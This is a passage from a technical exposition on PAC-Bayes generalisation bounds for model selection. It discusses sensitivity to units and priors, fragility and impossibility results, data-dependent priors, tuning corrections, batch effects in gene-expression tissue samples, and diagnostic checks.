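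The KL divergence compares two distributions over weights, and the same predictions can correspond to very different weights. Take 60 tissues and two genes whose values are always +1 or −1. One linear classifier uses only gene 1 and makes no training errors. Another uses only gene 2 and makes six. Now record gene 2 in units ten times smaller, so that its values become +10 and −10. Neither classifier changes a single prediction, but the Gaussian margin bound ranks them the other way round:

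| | Training errors | Bound, original units | Bound, gene 2 multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on gene 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Classifier on gene 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The posterior adds noise to the weight of every gene, including genes the classifier ignores. Once gene 2 has values ten times larger, the noise on its weight overwhelms the signal from gene 1.

The ranking also depends on the width of the prior, which the margin bound sets equal to the posterior's. With 5,000 genes, making the prior alone 10% wider adds about 43 nats to the divergence without changing the classifier. Moving the prior's centre from the origin to the posterior's centre also leaves the classifier unchanged, but it removes the usual divergence, which is 12.5 nats at μ = 5.

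Taking logarithms of the data can change the bound for a conjunction of stumps, although changing the units does not, because a change of units stretches a threshold's interval and the gene's range equally. If a gene ranges from 20 to 16,000 and any threshold from 300 to 1,000 works, the interval adds 3.1 nats on the original scale and 1.7 on a logarithmic one.

One reply is that the prior should change when the description changes. *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (2019) uses the fact that the KL divergence stays the same if the same invertible transformation is applied to both distributions. In the example, making the random weights on gene 2 ten times smaller in both the prior and the posterior restores the bounds of 0.20 and 0.37. This is correct, but somebody still has to choose the units in which to apply the equal-width prior. Dividing each gene by its standard deviation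 is a reasonable convention, though it gives thousands of irrelevant genes the same influence as the relevant ones.

Neural networks also pose a problem because different weights can define the same function. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by it leaves the function unchanged. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) used a related symmetry to inflate the weights of a network trained on handwritten digits. Its PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, while its test error barely changed.

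*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) fixes this fault. It takes the lowest divergence over all such rescalings, or merges all the weights related by rescaling before computing the divergence. Merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so the resulting bound is valid and never higher than the original, and in some cases it goes from useless to informative. Searching over these rescalings requires no union bound, because every rescaled prior describes the same distribution over functions. This is not true of a gene's units, because changing the width of the prior on that gene's weight changes the distribution over functions, so a researcher who tries several widths must correct for them.

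### Fragile measures and impossibility results

Zhang and Louis make a broader criticism. Small changes in training that barely affect a network's accuracy can greatly change the measures meant to predict it, a problem they call fragility. They trained three kinds of image classifier on two data sets, with seven learning rates, two optimisers and two stopping rules, and compared pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most 0.01. A standard PAC-Bayes measure with a prior centred at the origin typically differed by a factor of 1.7 within a pair. A version that adapts to the size of each weight differed by only about 9%, so the problem can be partly fixed.

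They also found measures that barely change when they should. The origin-centred measure gave nearly identical values for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the much harder CIFAR-10. In a compression bound by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, which increases with the length of the compressed network's description, the KL divergence stayed almost constant as the training set grew. The bound was tight mainly because it included the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose towards its test error.

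A flat KL divergence is less damaging for model selection than it may seem. Picking one gene out of 5,000 takes 8.5 nats whether there are 60 tissues or 600, and dividing by the sample size shrinks the penalty as it should. Model selection also compares candidates on the same data, so the measure doesn't need to detect that another data set is harder. However, a uniform prior gives the same 8.5 nats to a gene with a real role in the disease and to one that matches by luck, so the bound ranks one-gene rules only by their training errors and the widths of their threshold intervals.

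One bound did follow the difficulty of the data. It uses the marginal likelihood of the functions that a network architecture tends to produce. It does not depend on the trained weights, so it is the same for every optimiser and learning rate and cannot help to choose between them. Zhang and Louis accept this limitation, and they point out that stability alone proves little, because the number of parameters is perfectly stable but predicts error poorly.

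*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that some of these failures are unavoidable. It calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution of data. In the overparameterised setting, where a model has more than enough freedom to fit its training data, no bound computed from only the training set and the learned classifier can be uniformly tight. Even a bound that also depends on the algorithm cannot be tight for every distribution if the algorithm is accurate on certain distributions.

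As a simplified example, suppose a classifier fits 60 tissue samples perfectly. It may have found the true rule, or the labels may have been coin tosses that a flexible model was able to fit. If the training set and the classifier are the same in both cases, so is the bound. The true error in the second case is 0.5, so a valid bound must be at least 0.5, which is far too high for the first case.

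The theorem also limits the argument that a loose bound can rank models if its gap is constant. If the gap were the same for all algorithms and distributions, subtracting it would produce a uniformly tight measure, which the theorem rules out. The gap could still be nearly constant across the few candidates in one study, but that depends on the particular data and models, and no general theorem can guarantee it.

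Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested how well more than 40 complexity measures ranked over 10,000 networks, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* reports that many of the measures were negatively correlated with generalisation. Two measures that combined the size of the weights with sharpness, the rise in loss when the weights are perturbed, had rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.40. Ignoring ties, these correspond to ordering about 68% and 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

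Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, reply that the fault may lie in combining sharpness and complexity into one number. They compare only pairs of networks in which one has both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and count how often that network generalises worse. With well-chosen measures, the two quantities explained generalisation well in most settings, especially when sharpness was measured under sizeable perturbations and complexity was measured on the function instead of the weights, but some settings remained unexplained. The method cannot rank two candidates when one fits better and the other is simpler, so it leaves out the hardest comparisons in model selection, including the choice between one gene and two.

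All the experiments in this group used deep networks, mostly on images and with far more than 60 examples, so they provide no direct evidence about gene rules or linear classifiers on tissue samples. The dependence on description still applies to these models, as the two-gene example shows with simple arithmetic.

### Priors built from the sample

The failures described so far can occur even when the bound is valid. Researchers can also break the theorem's conditions without noticing, and a model may then have the lowest bound only because that bound is invalid.

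The intensity filter that cut the colon data to 2,000 genes used all 62 tissues, including those later used for testing. It ignored the labels, so it probably did little harm, but the guarantee holds only with a prior over all 6,500 measured genes, which adds 1.2 nats. A filter that uses the labels is much more dangerous. A prior over only the best 100 of the 2,000 genes leaves out 3.0 nats per one-gene rule, and those 100 are the genes most likely to fit by luck.

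The ranges of the genes need the same care. The measuring instrument's range is a safe choice, but if it is ten times as wide as the range in the sample, each gene adds 2.3 nats. Scaling factors for linear classifiers can likewise come from an earlier study.

Without outside information, the researcher can split the sample. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* uses each half to build the voters and the prior for the other half, so no tissue is used only for training. The certificate covers a weighted average of the risks of the two votes. With 30 tissues in each half and a training error of 10%, the certificate is 0.38 even when the penalty for moving away from the prior is zero. *Wireless Network Intelligence at the Edge* (2018) describes an alternative, a differentially private prior, whose penalty includes a term that grows as mε². At ε = 0.5, that term is already 15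 for 60 tissues.

### Tuning without a union bound

Researchers usually try more options than they report. Suppose they test ten prior widths, ten ways of filtering the genes and ten transformations of the measurements, all on the same 60 tissues. Even if each of the 1,000 combinations would be a valid prior on its own, the lowest bound needs an extra ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. In the opening example, this raises the limit from 0.36 to 0.45.

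Leaving out the correction can change the ranking if the candidates did not all go through the same search. When a new method with 1,000 tuned priors is compared with an old one with a single fixed prior, the omission favours the new method by about three training errors at this sample size.

The analyst can fix this by writing down the list of priors before computing any bounds and applying the union bound to the whole list. If nobody recorded the search, the only safe certificate comes from tissues that were not used in it.

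### Tissues from the same batch

Laboratories process tissues in batches, and small differences in temperature or chemicals shift the measurements of a whole batch. The tissues are therefore not independent, so 60 of them hold less information than the theorem assumes.

*Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data* (2009) extends the theorem to examples that have the same distribution but depend on each other. It represents each example as a point in a graph and draws a line between any two that are dependent. It then colours the points so that joined points have different colours, which makes the examples of each colour independent. The bound divides the sample size by the number of colours, or by a slightly smaller fractional version of that number. This number is hard to find for a general graph, but for separate batches of equal size it is the batch size.

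If the 60 tissues in the opening example come from 30 patients, two from each, they need two colours and count as 30 examples, which raises the bound from 0.36 to 0.51. If they come in six batches of ten, they need ten colours and count as six examples, which raises the bound to 0.89. The calculation assumes worst-case dependence within a batch, and the true loss of information may be much smaller.

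The correction does not help if the batches differ systematically from future samples. If a laboratory processed all the tumours in four batches and all the healthy tissues in two others, a gene that responds to the processing chemicals could separate the classes perfectly. Both the bound and ordinary cross-validation would favour a model that used this gene. The study should be designed so that each batch contains both classes and the test tissues come from batches not used in training.

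### Checks before using the ranking

The easiest check is to compare the spread of the candidates' bounds with the spread of their cross-validated errors. Suppose 20 candidates have bounds from 0.45 to 0.75 and cross-validated errors from 0.16 to 0.24. With 60 tissues, each error has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the differences between them may be mostly noise. The much larger spread of the bounds must then come mainly from the complexity penalty, so selecting by the bound in effect means choosing the simplest model. That may be a sensible way to break ties, but it is no evidence that the simplest model is the most accurate. If the bounds all lie within 0.02 of each other while the cross-validated errors differ by 0.15, the bound is little help in choosing between the models.

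If sorting the candidates by KL divergence alone gives the same order as the full bound, the training errors had no influence on the ranking. Plotting each candidate's training error against its divergence also helps. When the candidates share a prior, one with both higher training error and higher divergence than another has the higher bound, however the bound weighs the two, so the researcher can drop it from the comparison by bound. The choice among the rest depends on that weighting, and cross-validation should count for more than the bound there.

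To test whether the ranking depends on how the data and prior are described, the researcher can recompute the bounds with the gene measurements on a logarithmic scale, in standardised units and with a somewhat wider prior. If a different model has the lowest bound each time, the ranking depends on the description. These trials are for diagnosis, and reporting the lowest bound among them would require a correction. The researcher can also use the pairwise comparison of Zhang and Louis to measure how far the bounds differ between candidates with similar cross-validated errors. Their tolerance of 0.01 is much too fine for 60 tissues, and 0.05 would be more realistic.

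Shuffling the labels can reveal an invalid bound. With 40 tumours and 20 healthy tissues, no classifier can have a true risk below one third once the labels are unrelated to the genes. The researcher shuffles the labels a few hundred times and repeats every step that used them, including any filtering and tuning. If more than about 5% of the final bounds fall below one third, some step has invalidated the bound. Passing this test means little at such a small sample size, because the bounds are often so high that even a badly flawed one stays above one third. To check for batch effects, the researcher can repeat the cross-validation with whole batches as folds. A candidate whose error then rises sharply has probably learned to recognise the batch.
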